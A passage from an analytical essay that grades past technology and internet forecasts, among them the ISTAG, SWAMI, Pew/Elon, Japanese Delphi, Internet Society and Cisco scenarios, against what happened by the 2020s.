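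Both explanations fit parts of the table. Walking through immigration requires governments to agree, as Eden's account would suggest. The other explanation better fits the copy of Dimitrios that talks to his wife, because a common standard would not make her any happier to talk to it.

### The dark scenarios

In 2005 the European Commission launched a project called SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) to examine what could go wrong. David Wright and colleagues published its results as a book in 2008. According to Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, the team wrote "dark scenarios" in which criminals and companies misuse identity data, and hackers attack the systems people depend on. In these scenarios, people also lose access to services because systems don't work together or have the wrong profile of them. Citizens live under surveillance, and only some can afford the technology.

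In his foreword, Aarts described a lecture at which his usual case for ambient intelligence failed to impress the audience and an Austrian listener called it "both ingenious and ridiculous". He admitted that he and his colleagues had paid little attention to trust, security, the law or social exclusion.

All these kinds of harm have since occurred, and the warnings have proved more accurate than the hopes. In 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme automatically compared tax and welfare records and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

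The comparison favours warnings, though. A hope such as Carmen's shared commute comes true only if millions of people change their habits, whereas a few large cases are enough to confirm a warning about data leaks. The warnings were also less specific about the cause. Equifax and Robodebt involved ordinary databases rather than sensors, so people would have needed protection even without ambient intelligence.

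The 2001 experts had foreseen several of these harms. They listed serious security breaches, identity theft and people being locked out of their own services as "show stoppers" for a system like Maria's. Such harms did occur, but they did not stop adoption as the experts had expected, and people went on moving more of their lives online. Even common harms may not make victims leave, especially when work, banking and public services have also moved online.

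### Wireless life in 2020

The Wireless World Research Forum, a group of telecoms companies and researchers, produced a second set of scenarios about everyday life. *User scenarios 2020* (Sørensen, Skouby and colleagues, 2009) starts from the Forum's vision of seven trillion wireless devices serving seven billion people, or a thousand each. The Forum first set the date for this vision as 2017, then moved it to 2020.

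The writers listed 13 driving forces, which vary in strength between stories, and 37 "fundamental drivers", which hold in all of them. They chose places and characters, picked a "wow" effect for each story and wrote seven:

- **California:** Juliet, a photographer, follows her children on a map while riding home in a car that runs on an overhead rail.
- **Rural China:** Chenyu compares prices at a market and pays for her bus by phone.
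- **Frankfurt:** Svend, a journalist, records an interview and streams it to his office.
- **Argentina:** Pedro tags his organic wine so that European buyers can check how he made it.
- **Kenya:** Ama studies history at university from her village.
- **Sydney:** An Indian tourist's pacemaker misbehaves, and his heart centre in Calcutta sends him to a local hospital.
- **Germany:** Sabine gets through a day of work, traffic and family.

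Sørensen and colleagues call the stories user-centred, but they had no money to involve users directly and relied on existing studies and on interviews and comments from Forum members. The stories differ much more by country than by how the future turns out, and the drivers don't always fit this design. For example, worldwide growth of the wireless industry is rated high for Frankfurt and low for Argentina, although a worldwide trend can have only one strength at a time.

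The number of devices has fallen far short of the seven trillion envisioned. Ericsson counted 4.5 billion machines on mobile networks in 2025. Even ten times that number, to allow for Wi-Fi devices and electronic tags, would be less than 1% of seven trillion.

Chenyu's morning is much closer to what happened. By 2020 people in China routinely paid by phone, compared prices on it and sent relatives pictures of things they might buy. But Chenyu pays small fees to search for goods and to get a map of the shops, whereas in practice advertising and personal data usually cover such costs. The 2001 experts had suggested funding services this way before Facebook existed. Eight years later, when Google and Facebook were already large, the Forum's scenario still had her paying for each search.

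The small annoyances in the stories have matched real life better than the impressive inventions. Pedro can't remember his passwords and keeps them on paper in a drawer. Juliet often switches off the system that tracks her groceries because it gets the stock wrong. The most striking invention in her story is an overhead rail, which nobody uses to commute today.

Ama attends lectures by laptop, and Juliet's whole suburb of 20,000 households meets by video. Both scenes came true in 2020, when the pandemic moved lessons and meetings online around the world, but no story includes a pandemic. The writers listed the growing importance of health to users as one of 13 driving forces, and they rated it low in four of the six stories that have ratings. A check of outcomes alone would count remote learning as a success for the stories, but a school authority reading them in 2009 would have had no reason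 to prepare for a sudden closure of every school.

The fundamental drivers can be checked as forecasts. One was that very large online networks would produce an explosion of new social groups, which they did. Another was that democratisation would increase, yet by most measures democracy declined worldwide during the 2010s. The Forum treated the two as separate background trends, so none of its stories deals with whether the networks might affect politics.

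### Did the vision help to create its own future?

Unlike most scenarios, ISTAG's stories had sponsors who could fund work towards the future they described. In 2001 ISTAG advised the Commission to build its next information technology research programme around ambient intelligence. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon put the budget for electronics, materials science and engineering at €3.7 billion over four years. Aarts wrote in 2003 that Philips had to keep "evangelising" the vision throughout the company and Europe "in order to make it come true".

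The money and enthusiasm produced a research field with its own laboratories, conferences and journals. Philips also made some products. In 2005 it equipped a radiology suite at a Chicago children's hospital with animations and a game that prepare children to lie still in a scanner. This is a modest use of ambient intelligence, limited to a single room with a clear purpose.

There is little sign that the ambient intelligence vision produced the technologies in the scenarios that most people now use. European research may have contributed to the networks and components inside phones, but the iPhone came from an American company. It succeeded by giving people a device to control, whereas ambient intelligence was meant to free them from controlling devices.

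The vision may even have held the field back. In 2003 ISTAG asked researchers to treat it as an "imagined concept" and not as a list of requirements, but José and colleagues found that it had become "almost normative". A few scenes, such as the fridge that orders food and the lights that follow a person's mood, disproportionately influenced what researchers worked on. Problems such as poverty, isolation in big cities and road safety got less attention, although existing technology might have helped with them sooner. When the vision wasn't realized on time, its promoters revised it and moved it further into the future, as Aarts did in 2009.

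A sponsored scenario may come true more because of its funding than because of its writers' foresight. But if it fails despite years of funding, as the scenarios about Dimitrios and Annette mostly had by 2010, that is stronger evidence against its assumptions than the failure of a scenario that nobody tried to carry out.

The opposite can happen with warnings, because a good one may prevent what it describes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to see the data that organisations hold about them and, in many cases, to have it deleted. If the law has prevented a harm that SWAMI warned about, that warning will look wrong when checked against events, whether or not SWAMI contributed to the law.

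## What expert panels expected digital life to be like in 2020

In four surveys between 2005 and 2011, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina showed hundreds of people short written scenarios for 2020 and counted how many agreed with each. The stories about Dimitrios and Chenyu don't show how many experts believed them.

The project began as an attempt to repeat Pool's study of old telephone forecasts. In 2003 researchers at Elon gathered more than 4,200 predictions about the internet that roughly 1,000 people had made between 1990 and 1995. Lee Rainie of Pew and Janna Quitney Anderson of Elon then asked many of the same people to make new predictions.

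### Who answered

The panel for *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) began with an earlier survey. About 200 long-time experts from the collection of old predictions took that survey and brought in colleagues, for a total of 304. All 304 received the new survey and could pass it on. The organisers also invited members of bodies such as the Internet Society and people on Pew's mailing list. More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993, and only about a quarter lived outside North America.

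Later panels grew in much the same way, with some invitations sent through Facebook and Twitter. The figures for 2007–08 and 2009–10 come from *The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008) and *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010). The 2011 figure comes from *Pew* (Burt, 2012), a news story for the trade site eWeek.

| Survey | People who answered | Question |
|---|---|---|
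| 2005–06 | 742 | Seven scenarios: agree or disagree |
| 2007–08 | 1,196 (578 experts, 618 others) | Eight scenarios: mostly agree or mostly disagree |
| 2009–10 | 895 (371 long-time experts, 524 others) | Ten pairs of opposite scenarios: choose the likelier |
| 2011 | 1,021 | Eight pairs: choose the likelier |

The results represent only the people who answered. Nobody has a list of all internet experts from which to draw a random sample, so the organisers could not calculate a margin of error. People also tend to pass a survey on to colleagues who think like them, and a larger panel doesn't correct for that.

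Anderson and Rainie found it striking that the less prominent respondents answered much like the well-known ones. In 2007–08, 77% of the experts expected phones to become the main way of getting online, compared with 81% of everyone who answered. The similarity is weak reassurance, because both groups were interested enough in the internet's future to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

### Several claims in each scenario

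The organisers wrote the scenarios to provoke comments. They took ideas from foresight reports and combined several in each scenario, mixing good outcomes with bad ones. In one scenario from 2005–06, mobile networks work together perfectly, reach "anyone anywhere on the globe" and cost users very little. A panellist who believed only two of these claims still had to agree or disagree with the whole scenario. Each added claim also made the scenario less likely to come true.

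From 2009 the organisers offered pairs of opposite scenarios instead, which made it harder to agree with everything. But many respondents wrote that both outcomes were likely to some degree, or that they would have preferred a third option. In 2009–10, 61% chose a future in which information flows online with few restrictions, and many of them added that this was what they hoped for, not necessarily what they expected.

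### The eight predictions in the look-back

In December 2020 the organisers compared eight of their topics with what had happened and interviewed nine former panellists (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020). *Predicting the Internet* discusses each outcome without formally grading it, and its headlines often simplify the scenarios that people had voted on.

The table below grades the original wording of each scenario. A scenario is right if its main claims had come true by the end of 2020, partly right if only some had, and wrong if none had. It is ungradable if its main claims have no agreed measure. There are nine scenarios because the look-back covers virtual reality with two. The percentages for 2007–08 and for human intelligence are from the experts alone.

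| Scenario for 2020 | Agreed | Disagreed | By the end of 2020 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has made people smarter, and they make better choices (2009–10) | 81% | 16% | Research pointed both ways | Ungradable |
| Online cooperation has made institutions significantly more efficient and responsive (2009–10) | 72% | 26% | Most governments had become more responsive, but most Americans doubted that their politicians listened | Ungradable |
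| Mobile communication is available to anyone anywhere, at extremely low cost (2005–06) | 56% | 43% | 93% of people had 3G coverage or better, but prices varied enormously | Partly right |
| Knowledge workers have willingly stopped separating work from private time, and are better off (2007–08) | 56% | 29% | The pandemic had moved office work into homes | Partly right |
| Most people in technologically savvy communities get more done in virtual reality than in the real world, and many become addicted (2005–06) | 56% | 39% | Virtual reality was still mainly a niche for games | Wrong |
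| Most well-equipped internet users spend part of each day in virtual or augmented worlds (2007–08) | 55% | 30% | Most people did not use augmented reality regularly | Wrong |
| Western firms can't help authoritarian governments to block or monitor protesters without significant penalties elsewhere (2011) | 51% | 34% | Some firms helped governments to censor critics | Wrong |
| The internet has turned the world into one big space, and English displaces some languages (2005–06) | 42% | 57% | Almost half the world was offline, and most users had other first languages | Wrong |
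| The internet has greatly increased tolerance, with less violence, sectarian strife and hate crime (2007–08) | 32% | 56% | The FBI recorded more hate crimes in 2020 than in 2007 | Wrong |

Vogels and colleagues call the prediction about work "indisputably true" because of the pandemic, which is too generous. The panel agreed to a scenario in which people willingly give up the boundary between work and personal life and benefit from doing so, but in 2020 many people had no choice. The prediction still deserves some credit, because phones and email had already blurred the boundary before the pandemic.

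The mobile prediction was nearly right about coverage and wrong about price. A gigabyte of data cost $0.88 on average in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $75.20 in Zimbabwe, less than 600 miles away. In 2019, 3.6 billion people were not using the internet. Some panellists came closer to describing 2020 than the majority did. In 2005–06 they warned that companies without competitors would build the networks and that poorer people might struggle to afford them.

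According to the look-back's headline, 51% of experts in 2011 thought technology firms would protect users from governments, but the scenario was about companies from democratic countries operating under authoritarian rulers. That scenario did not come true. In August 2020, for example, the Belarusian subsidiary of the Austrian operator A1 followed the authorities' orders to slow mobile internet in Minsk during mass protests, and A1 faced no serious penalty in its other markets. The opposite scenario, in which firms earn significant income by censoring for such governments, did not come true either.

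David Clark, an internet pioneer at MIT, said English would not take over because it is easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. In December 2020, 61% of websites were still in English, though only about a quarter of users spoke it. The scenario's claim that English displaces "some" languages is almost impossible to refute, because small languages die out every year for many reasons. Its other prediction, a single worldwide space, did not come true.

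Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had predicted more polarisation, pointed out in 2020 that tolerance had grown in at least one respect, as acceptance of same-sex marriage had spread quickly across the United States. But the scenario's measures of tolerance were violence, sectarian strife and hate crime, and on those the majority was right to doubt the scenario.

### Clearer cases in the original reports

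The look-back covers only a minority of the 33 scenarios and pairs in the four surveys. It leaves out nine scenarios from the first two surveys, six of which contain claims that can be checked against what happened. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet in a new survey* (2008) has the full wording of those from 2007–08.

| Scenario for 2020 | Agreed | Disagreed | By the end of 2020 | Grade |
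|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers have improved the original internet instead of replacing it (2007–08) | 78% | 6% | The basic design was the same | Right |
| The mobile phone is most people's main way online (2007–08) | 77% | 22% | It was | Right |
| People dictate to devices in public and type on projected keyboards (2007–08) | 64% | 21% | Voice assistants were common, projected keyboards were not | Partly right |
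| People who reject technology live apart, and some turn to violence (2005–06) | 58% | 35% | A few attacks, but no such separate group | Partly right |
| Global networks have completely blurred national borders (2005–06) | 52% | 44% | Nation-states remained, and many controlled the internet more tightly | Wrong |
| Copyright owners bill users automatically, and internet providers report those who evade the system (2007–08) | 31% | 60% | No such general system existed | Wrong |

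The phone scenario is the easiest to check because it included a number. In it, the poorer three-quarters of the world's population make up at least half of all internet users, up from about 30% in 2005. About 4.2 billion people were online in 2019. The richest quarter of the world is about 1.9 billion people, so even if all of them were online, the rest made up more than half of all users. The scenario also described phones as the only internet connection for most of the world, which was too strong because almost half of the world's people had no connection.

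Violence by people who reject technology did happen. In 2011 a Mexican group opposed to nanotechnology sent a bomb that injured two university lecturers. In 2020 arsonists in Britain burned mobile masts because they believed that 5G helped spread COVID-19. But that belief had spread on social media, so the arsonists were hardly a group living apart from modern technology. The scenario required only that "some" people commit violence, so a single attack could satisfy that part.

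The other three scenarios cannot be graded. Two are about whether greater openness makes the world better or makes people more forgiving. In the third, which 42% accepted, automated systems create dangers that people recognise only when it is too late to reverse them. If such dangers had arisen by 2020, people checking then might not yet have recognised them.

### Why the share that agrees is not a probability

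The 56% is the share of panellists who agreed with the scenario, not the chance they gave it, because each person answered yes or no without saying how sure they were. If every panellist had thought a scenario 55% likely, all would have agreed and the share would have been 100%. If 55% had been certain it would happen and the rest certain it would not, the share would have been 55%, although nobody thought the chance was 55%.

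Some experts voted for what they hoped would happen, or voted on only part of a scenario, and in 2007–08 up to 16% skipped a given question. A headline figure of 55% agreement therefore doesn't show whether 30% or 45% disagreed.

Still, treating the shares as probabilities shows how informative they were. The next table compares the panels' Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple rules: giving every scenario a 50% chance, and giving every one a 20% chance because detailed scenarios rarely come true in full.

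| Scenarios counted | Panels' shares | 50% each | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 graded right or wrong | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| All 13 gradable, with "partly right" as not happened | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| All 13 gradable, with "partly right" as happened | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The panels did better than a coin toss in every row, but they beat the sceptical 20% rule only when partly right scenarios count as successes. That rule is easier to choose now than it was in 2005, though counting the claims in each scenario would have given a reason to choose it then.

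The size of the majority seems to have mattered more than whether it agreed or disagreed with a scenario. Both scenarios with more than 75% agreement that could be graded came true, and none of the three that most panellists rejected did. Of the eight with 51% to 64% agreement, four were partly right and four were wrong. A planner reading these reports in 2008 could reasonably have relied on the phone forecast and ignored the narrow majorities.

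This pattern depends on leaving out the scenarios that can't be graded, including the one on which the panels agreed most. If a strict grader marked the claims about intelligence and responsive institutions as wrong and added them to the nine clear cases, the panels' score would worsen from 0.18 to 0.25, no better than a coin toss.

### What the panellists missed

Jamais Cascio, the futurist who values "usefully wrong" forecasts, argued against the writer Nicholas Carr in 2009 that the internet could make people smarter. In 2020 he told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He said futurists had treated it as a technology for thinking and finding information, when people mainly used it to interact. Cascio had doubted some people's fear at the time that Google would make everyone think alike. He thought Facebook and Twitter turned out to matter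 more because they demanded attention and provoked strong reactions.

Cascio also admitted that he and many others had welcomed the internet's power to connect marginalised people but had forgotten that some groups are marginalised because they are harmful.

Boese had studied online quarrels since the 1990s and was confident in 2007–08 that they would make people more extreme. She had expected face-to-face life to restrain the division and was surprised when it spread there too. She noted that feeds that choose posts for each user were not yet a powerful social force when she made her prediction.

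Louis Nauges, a strategist who had predicted in 2005–06 that mobile internet would dominate, said he had paid more attention to new technologies than to their effects on society. He called his predictions "reasonably accurate", but one of them was that most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second everywhere by 2020, which was far from true.

Other panellists had anticipated some of this. Larry Press, a professor in California, wrote in the 2009–10 survey that emotional and personality changes would probably be more noticeable than changes in intelligence. Jim Horning, a computer security scientist, expected in 2007–08 that people would sort themselves into online tribes and that the world would become less tolerant. Panellists could not express these predictions through their votes, because no scenario in the first two surveys was mainly about social networks, and the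 2009–10 pair of scenarios on intelligence had no option about emotion.

The comments are not necessarily a better guide for planners than the votes. Among thousands of comments, some will match events by luck, and others were wrong, such as one panellist's forecast that every newborn in industrialised countries would have an implanted chip before 2020. The look-back is also weak evidence of what a typical panellist missed, because most of the nine people interviewed had made comments that held up fairly well.

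### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record for comparison. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Experts answer the same questionnaire twice and see the group's answers in between. They estimate when each of several hundred developments, called topics, will happen. The 1992 survey had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that panels of specialists judged about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys to have come true at least in part. The figure is less impressive for topics that came true in full. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, has the results about 20 years after each survey:

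| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), the institute again found that about 70% of the 1,596 topics it checked from the surveys of the 1990s and 2001 had come true at least in part.

The Pew and Elon scenarios that a majority accepted did about as well as the Japanese topics. Of the ten scenarios that can be graded, two were right, four partly right and four wrong. Ten cases are too few to rank the methods, and the subjects differ, because most Japanese topics describe a technology or service, not its effect on people's intelligence or tolerance. The Japanese checks were also easier to pass in one respect, because the assessors did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, so a topic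 that came true late could still count.

Yokoo reports that a high proportion of the forecasts about information and communication technology were fully realised. The experts foresaw many online services long before the web. The 1971 panel expected a worldwide booking network for transport and hotels by 1980, and the 1987 panel expected a nationwide system for exchanging second-hand goods by 1994. The 1992 panel expected people to search and watch films and television in an electronic library by 2005, the year YouTube opened.

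When communication topics failed, it was often because another technology did the job first. The 1992 panel expected an international ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004, but the internet overtook it. The experts of 1987 expected electronic newspapers to arrive by satellite or terrestrial broadcast, and the assessors counted this as a failure for lack of demand. People did come to read newspapers electronically, but on the web, so a planner who had correctly prepared for the service would still have been wrong to buy transmitters for it.

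The Japanese surveys also lose minority views, because the published forecast is the median of all the answers. The 1997 panel forecast that livestock would be cloned from adult body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the panel had answered.

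## Futures of the internet, checked after their dates had passed

The Pew and Elon panels judged short scenarios one or two at a time. In the same years, the Internet Society (2009) and Cisco (2010), both with a direct interest in the internet, published full sets of scenarios about its future. The dates both sets looked ahead to have passed, so it is possible to check how well each set covered what happened.

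### The Internet Society's four stories

In October 2009 the Internet Society sent its members four stories that its senior staff had written. In *Future Internet Scenarios*, the society's chief operating officer, McNerney (2009), asked for comments and described the stories as plausible, not probable. The staff had started by asking whether the world would embrace or resist the open internet model, in which anyone can connect and offer a service without asking permission, and whether central command and control or a distributed and decentralised system would succeed.

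| | Distributed and decentralised | Command and control |
|---|---|---|
| Open model embraced | **Common Pool.** The open internet keeps growing, and newcomers face no barrier they can't overcome. | **Porous Garden.** Networks stay global, but people need particular networks and devices to reach content and services. |
| Open model resisted | **Boutique Networks.** The internet breaks up as separate groups each try to control a small part of it. | **Moats and Drawbridges.** A few big players dominate a heavily centralised internet, and newcomers struggle to enter or innovate. |

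In the Common Pool scenario, the big network companies spend years negotiating a joint "Future Network" whose versions turn out to be incompatible. Newcomers solve the problems with ugly technology that works, and the big companies then buy up their customers. In the Boutique Networks scenario, large operators micromanage the shrinking stock of IPv4 addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Some countries leave the shared system of domain names, and the IETF, the volunteer body that writes internet standards, is left to hobbyists.

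Sources differ on the year these scenarios were meant to reach. *The "Ubernet" is Not a Fait Accompli* (Rose, 2014), a reflection by a senior member of the Internet Society's staff, gives 2015. The blog web3.lu gives eight to ten years, which means 2019 at the latest. Either way, it would be unfair to blame the scenarios for missing the pandemic or generative AI.

### What members objected to in 2009

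Few members replied. Ten days after the launch, one of them complained that his were still the only comments on the website.

Christopher Wilkinson (2009), replying by email to the launch message, said the stories had too much insider jargon. He also said the grid needed a third dimension, whether people communicate in pairs or in groups, which would have given eight scenarios instead of four. His example was a study of online collaboration, not social media, but the shift from messages between two people to posts that thousands can read later mattered a great deal.

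Sivasubramanian Muthusamy (2009), in the same email discussion, thought the four futures might overlap and produce a new one, such as a future in which the open model largely prevails alongside some censorship and control of content. He found each story unnatural in some way. In Porous Garden, he questioned how phone makers, network operators and developers could all earn high profits while the networks failed to agree on how to connect.

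Muthusamy's idea of a mixture has held up better than any of the four stories, though it was much vaguer. He wrongly thought it far-fetched that governments would take their countries off the internet. Egypt did so for five days starting in January 2011, little more than a year later.

### Which of the four came true?

The number of internet users grew from about 4.2 billion in 2019 to 6.3 billion in 2026 (ITU, 2026). This growth doesn't help in choosing between the scenarios, because a centralised internet can grow as fast as an open one.

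| Subject | Evidence from 2019 to 2026 | Nearest story |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and standards | Networks in nearly every country use the same standards and exchange traffic | Common Pool |
| Phone software | Apple and Google supply the operating system of more than nine in ten smartphones | Moats and Drawbridges |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 60% of the cloud market | Moats and Drawbridges |
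| App stores | Apple kept other stores off the iPhone until 2024, when EU law forced it to admit them in Europe | Porous Garden |
| State control | Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024 | Boutique Networks |

No scenario fully matched events. Porous Garden comes closest to everyday internet use, because most people reach services through apps that Apple or Google has approved. But in that scenario content also depended on particular networks, which did not happen. The same app works on any operator's network, and most popular services run on both iPhones and Android phones. Events also resolved Muthusamy's puzzle, because the platform owners grew very rich, most operators did not, and the networks stayed connected.

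The Internet Society had picked the right subject. Governments, courts and companies still argue about openness and central control more than about almost anything else on the internet. But neither issue had a single outcome. China resisted the open model, while most of Europe did not. Internet standards stayed decentralised, but app stores and cloud computing became centralised, so a single user now depends on both kinds of system.

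In 2014 Rose found developments related to each scenario, but found that Common Pool continued to thrive. She was answering an article in *The Economist* that had treated something like Porous Garden as inevitable. Her main evidence was that nearly three billion users were benefiting from the internet, but they could also have benefited in Porous Garden. Common Pool was also the future her organisation campaigned for.

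She also sorted the evidence differently from the table above. She treated government censorship as a sign of Moats and Drawbridges, a scenario about a few dominant players. She treated logins that tie users to particular services as a sign of Boutique Networks, but the login systems that spread were mostly Google's and Facebook's, so they fit Moats and Drawbridges better. If two readers can put the same fact in different cells, the count for each cell depends heavily on who counts.

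### Cisco's four futures for 2025

Cisco developed its internet scenarios with Global Business Network, a consultancy that Peter Schwartz had co-founded after running Shell's scenario team. According to *The evolving Internet in 2025* (Rueda‐Sabater and Derosby, 2011), the team fixed a set of premises, combined the other drivers into three axes, then chose four scenarios from the many possible.

Cisco's *The Evolving Internet* (2010) lists five premises. All four scenarios share them, which makes them the easiest part of the set to grade.

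| Premise | What happened by 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most growth in internet markets happens outside high-income countries | Most new users live outside them | Right for users |
| Global governance stays substantially the same | The same bodies run names and standards, though the US gave up its formal oversight in 2016 | Mostly right |
| "Digital natives" relate to the internet in markedly different ways | No agreed measure | Too vague |
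| The QWERTY keyboard is not the main interface | Most people use phones, but type on a picture of the same keyboard | Depends on the meaning of "keyboard" |
| People pay in many more ways, and flat pricing is rare | Prepaid bundles spread, but flat monthly fees are still common | Half right |

The first premise held by a wide margin when measured by users, who grew from 2 billion in 2010 to 6.1 billion in 2025. High-income countries have only about 1.4 billion people, so most of the 4.1 billion new users must live elsewhere. But the premise was about markets, and rich countries still account for much of the spending.

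The three axes were whether investment in broadband would be extensive or limited, whether technology would advance by breakthroughs or small steps, and whether users' demand would be unbridled or constrained. The table separates each scenario's cause from its effect.

| Scenario | Cause | Did it happen? | Effect | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Frontiers | Technology makes connections and devices cheaper, despite limited investment in networks | Cheaper, yes; limited investment, no | The internet becomes pervasive, with fierce competition from companies all over the world | Pervasive, yes; competition, only in part |
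| Insecure Growth | Relentless cyber attacks that governments can't stop | Yes | People and companies avoid relying on the internet, and secure alternatives are expensive | No |
| Short of the Promise | Long economic stagnation in many countries, protectionism and no technical breakthroughs | Partly | The internet spreads slowly | Only in the poorest countries |
| Bursting at the Seams | Boundless demand, and a backlash against US technology that prevents common standards | Demand and backlash, yes; failed standards, no | Bottlenecks frustrate users | Rarely |

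The Fluid Frontiers scenario came closest to what happened. The world's median price of a basic mobile data plan fell from 1.5% of income per head to 1.4% in 2025, according to ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025), and to 1.2% in 2026. But a few American and Chinese companies took most of the business, which in the scenario was spread around the world.

The other three scenarios were more accurate about causes than effects. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024. These figures include ordinary fraud carried out online and omit unreported losses, but the rise is clear. Users still moved more of their lives online. Basic protection also became cheaper instead of more expensive, as websites got free encryption certificates and messaging apps began to encrypt conversations automatically. Cisco's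 team had assumed that people would respond to danger by leaving, the same mistake the ISTAG experts made about their "show stoppers" in 2001.

Short of the Promise describes some places fairly well. According to ITU (2025), 36% of people in Africa were online in 2025, and mobile broadband costs the poorest 40% of earners in low-income and least developed economies about a fifth of their income. But economic stagnation alone didn't stop internet use from spreading. In Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, internet use rose strongly in the 2010s even though income per head barely grew or fell.

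The closest match to the Bursting at the Seams scenario came in March 2020, when Netflix and YouTube temporarily lowered their picture quality in Europe to reduce the load on networks during lockdown. Common standards survived the backlash. China and the United States excluded some of each other's companies, but both use the same 5G standard.

#### The combination that Cisco left out

Cisco's team wrote up four of the eight possible combinations of its three axes. On those axes, the internet of 2025 had extensive networks, at least one breakthrough, in generative AI, and fast-growing demand. None of the four scenarios combines all three. Investment is limited in Fluid Frontiers, demand is held back in two others, and networks can't keep up with demand in Bursting at the Seams.

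Judged by the set's own criteria, none of the four scenarios matched the outcome, because the team had chosen futures in which something goes wrong with investment, safety, the economy or capacity. A future in which networks keep up with demand would have given readers less to worry about and discuss. It would also have been the least useful one for Cisco, which sells network equipment, though nothing suggests that this influenced the choice.

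The investment axis was about broadband, so it also missed the largest investment of the period, which was in data centres. Eatherton (2025), in *Managing AI Fabrics*, slides by a Cisco executive, put the capital spending of four cloud companies at an estimated $335 billion for 2025. Much of it went on data centres for AI, where most of the traffic never leaves the building. Eatherton expects one AI data centre in 2028 to carry 1,600 petabits per second internally, nearly 900 times his figure of 1.8 for the whole internet today. Cisco sells networking equipment for data centres, so it has a commercial interest in these figures.

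AI might still bring about the Bursting at the Seams scenario, but later. AI traffic is negligible compared with video streaming, as Everson (2026) told a US Senate committee in July, though the number of tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) is growing nearly tenfold a year. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco report* (2026) summarises the company's new forecast, in which AI makes consumer traffic grow about 6.6-fold by the mid-2030s. Cisco has the same reason to expect heavy traffic now as it had in 2010.

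### What neither set contained

Neither set has a scenario about social media's effect on politics, although Facebook already had about 500 million users in 2010. A 2023 review of 496 studies by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that digital media tend to go with more political participation, and in established democracies also with lower trust, more populism and more polarisation. Most of the studies show only correlations. Even so, these political effects are larger than most of the effects on society in the eight stories.

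The planners seem to have missed it because they thought of the internet as something companies supply and people consume. In Cisco's axes, users appear as an amount of demand. Jose Callo Romero, secretary of the Internet Society's Peruvian branch, noticed the same thing in the email discussion that Muthusamy joined. He complained that the comments were all technical and hardly touched on content, which is what users see.

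Cisco's scenarios ran to 2025, so the pandemic and generative AI count as omissions. Cisco could have included a pandemic as an extra shock, of the kind the British analysts later listed separately from their grid. Generative AI is a harder case. Cisco's axis allowed for a breakthrough, but none of the scenarios specified one, so a reader in 2010 could not have prepared for it. In 2016 the Internet Society began a new project that looked five to seven years ahead and, according to the trade magazine CIO, named AI among six forces driving change. So planners were writing about AI some years before ChatGPT, when AI was already in the news.

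None of Cisco's four futures has governments censoring the internet or a few platforms dominating it either, though the Internet Society's staff cared most about those two subjects. The Internet Society had no scenario about crime or network capacity. Each organisation wrote about the risks to its own work, and a planner who read both sets would have been better prepared than one who read only one.

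### Why "a bit of each" is a weak result

Reality would look like a mixture of the scenarios in almost any set, so finding a mixture is not much evidence that a set succeeded. Rose concluded in 2014 that something close to a mixture had occurred, and the tables above could support the same conclusion for both sets.

One reason is that a planner who writes long enough scenarios can expect part of each to come true, even with poor judgement about every claim. Suppose each of four scenarios makes ten independent claims, and each claim has only a 20% chance of coming true. Each scenario then has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one claim right, and the chance that all four do is about 63%. With 20 claims per scenario, the chance for all four rises to about 95%.

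Scenario writers also push each future to an extreme, while real countries and companies fall somewhere in between. And with some 200 countries in the world, there will be one where the government cuts off the internet, one where a few firms dominate and one where small local networks flourish.

The most serious problem is that the verdict "a bit of each" may already be true when the scenarios are published. When web3.lu introduced the Internet Society's four scenarios, it remarked that all of them contained elements of the internet of the day. If so, the verdict described 2009 as well as it describes 2026, and its accuracy now is no evidence of foresight.

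A fair check would compare the scenarios with a simple forecast, such as "today's internet, with more users, more phones and bigger companies". That forecast would have matched 2019 about as well as any of the Internet Society's scenarios, and better than Boutique Networks. The scenarios as a set could have done better only if they had specified where each future would appear, for example that standards would stay open while app stores became closed systems.

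Knowing that reality is a mixture of scenarios also doesn't tell a planner how they affect one another. In April 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the Chinese government's orders. Because iPhone owners in China had no other app store, the closed store made the censorship easier to carry out. A planner who had prepared for the Porous Garden and Moats and Drawbridges scenarios separately could easily have overlooked this combination of platform and state control.

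### The internet in four ready-made worlds

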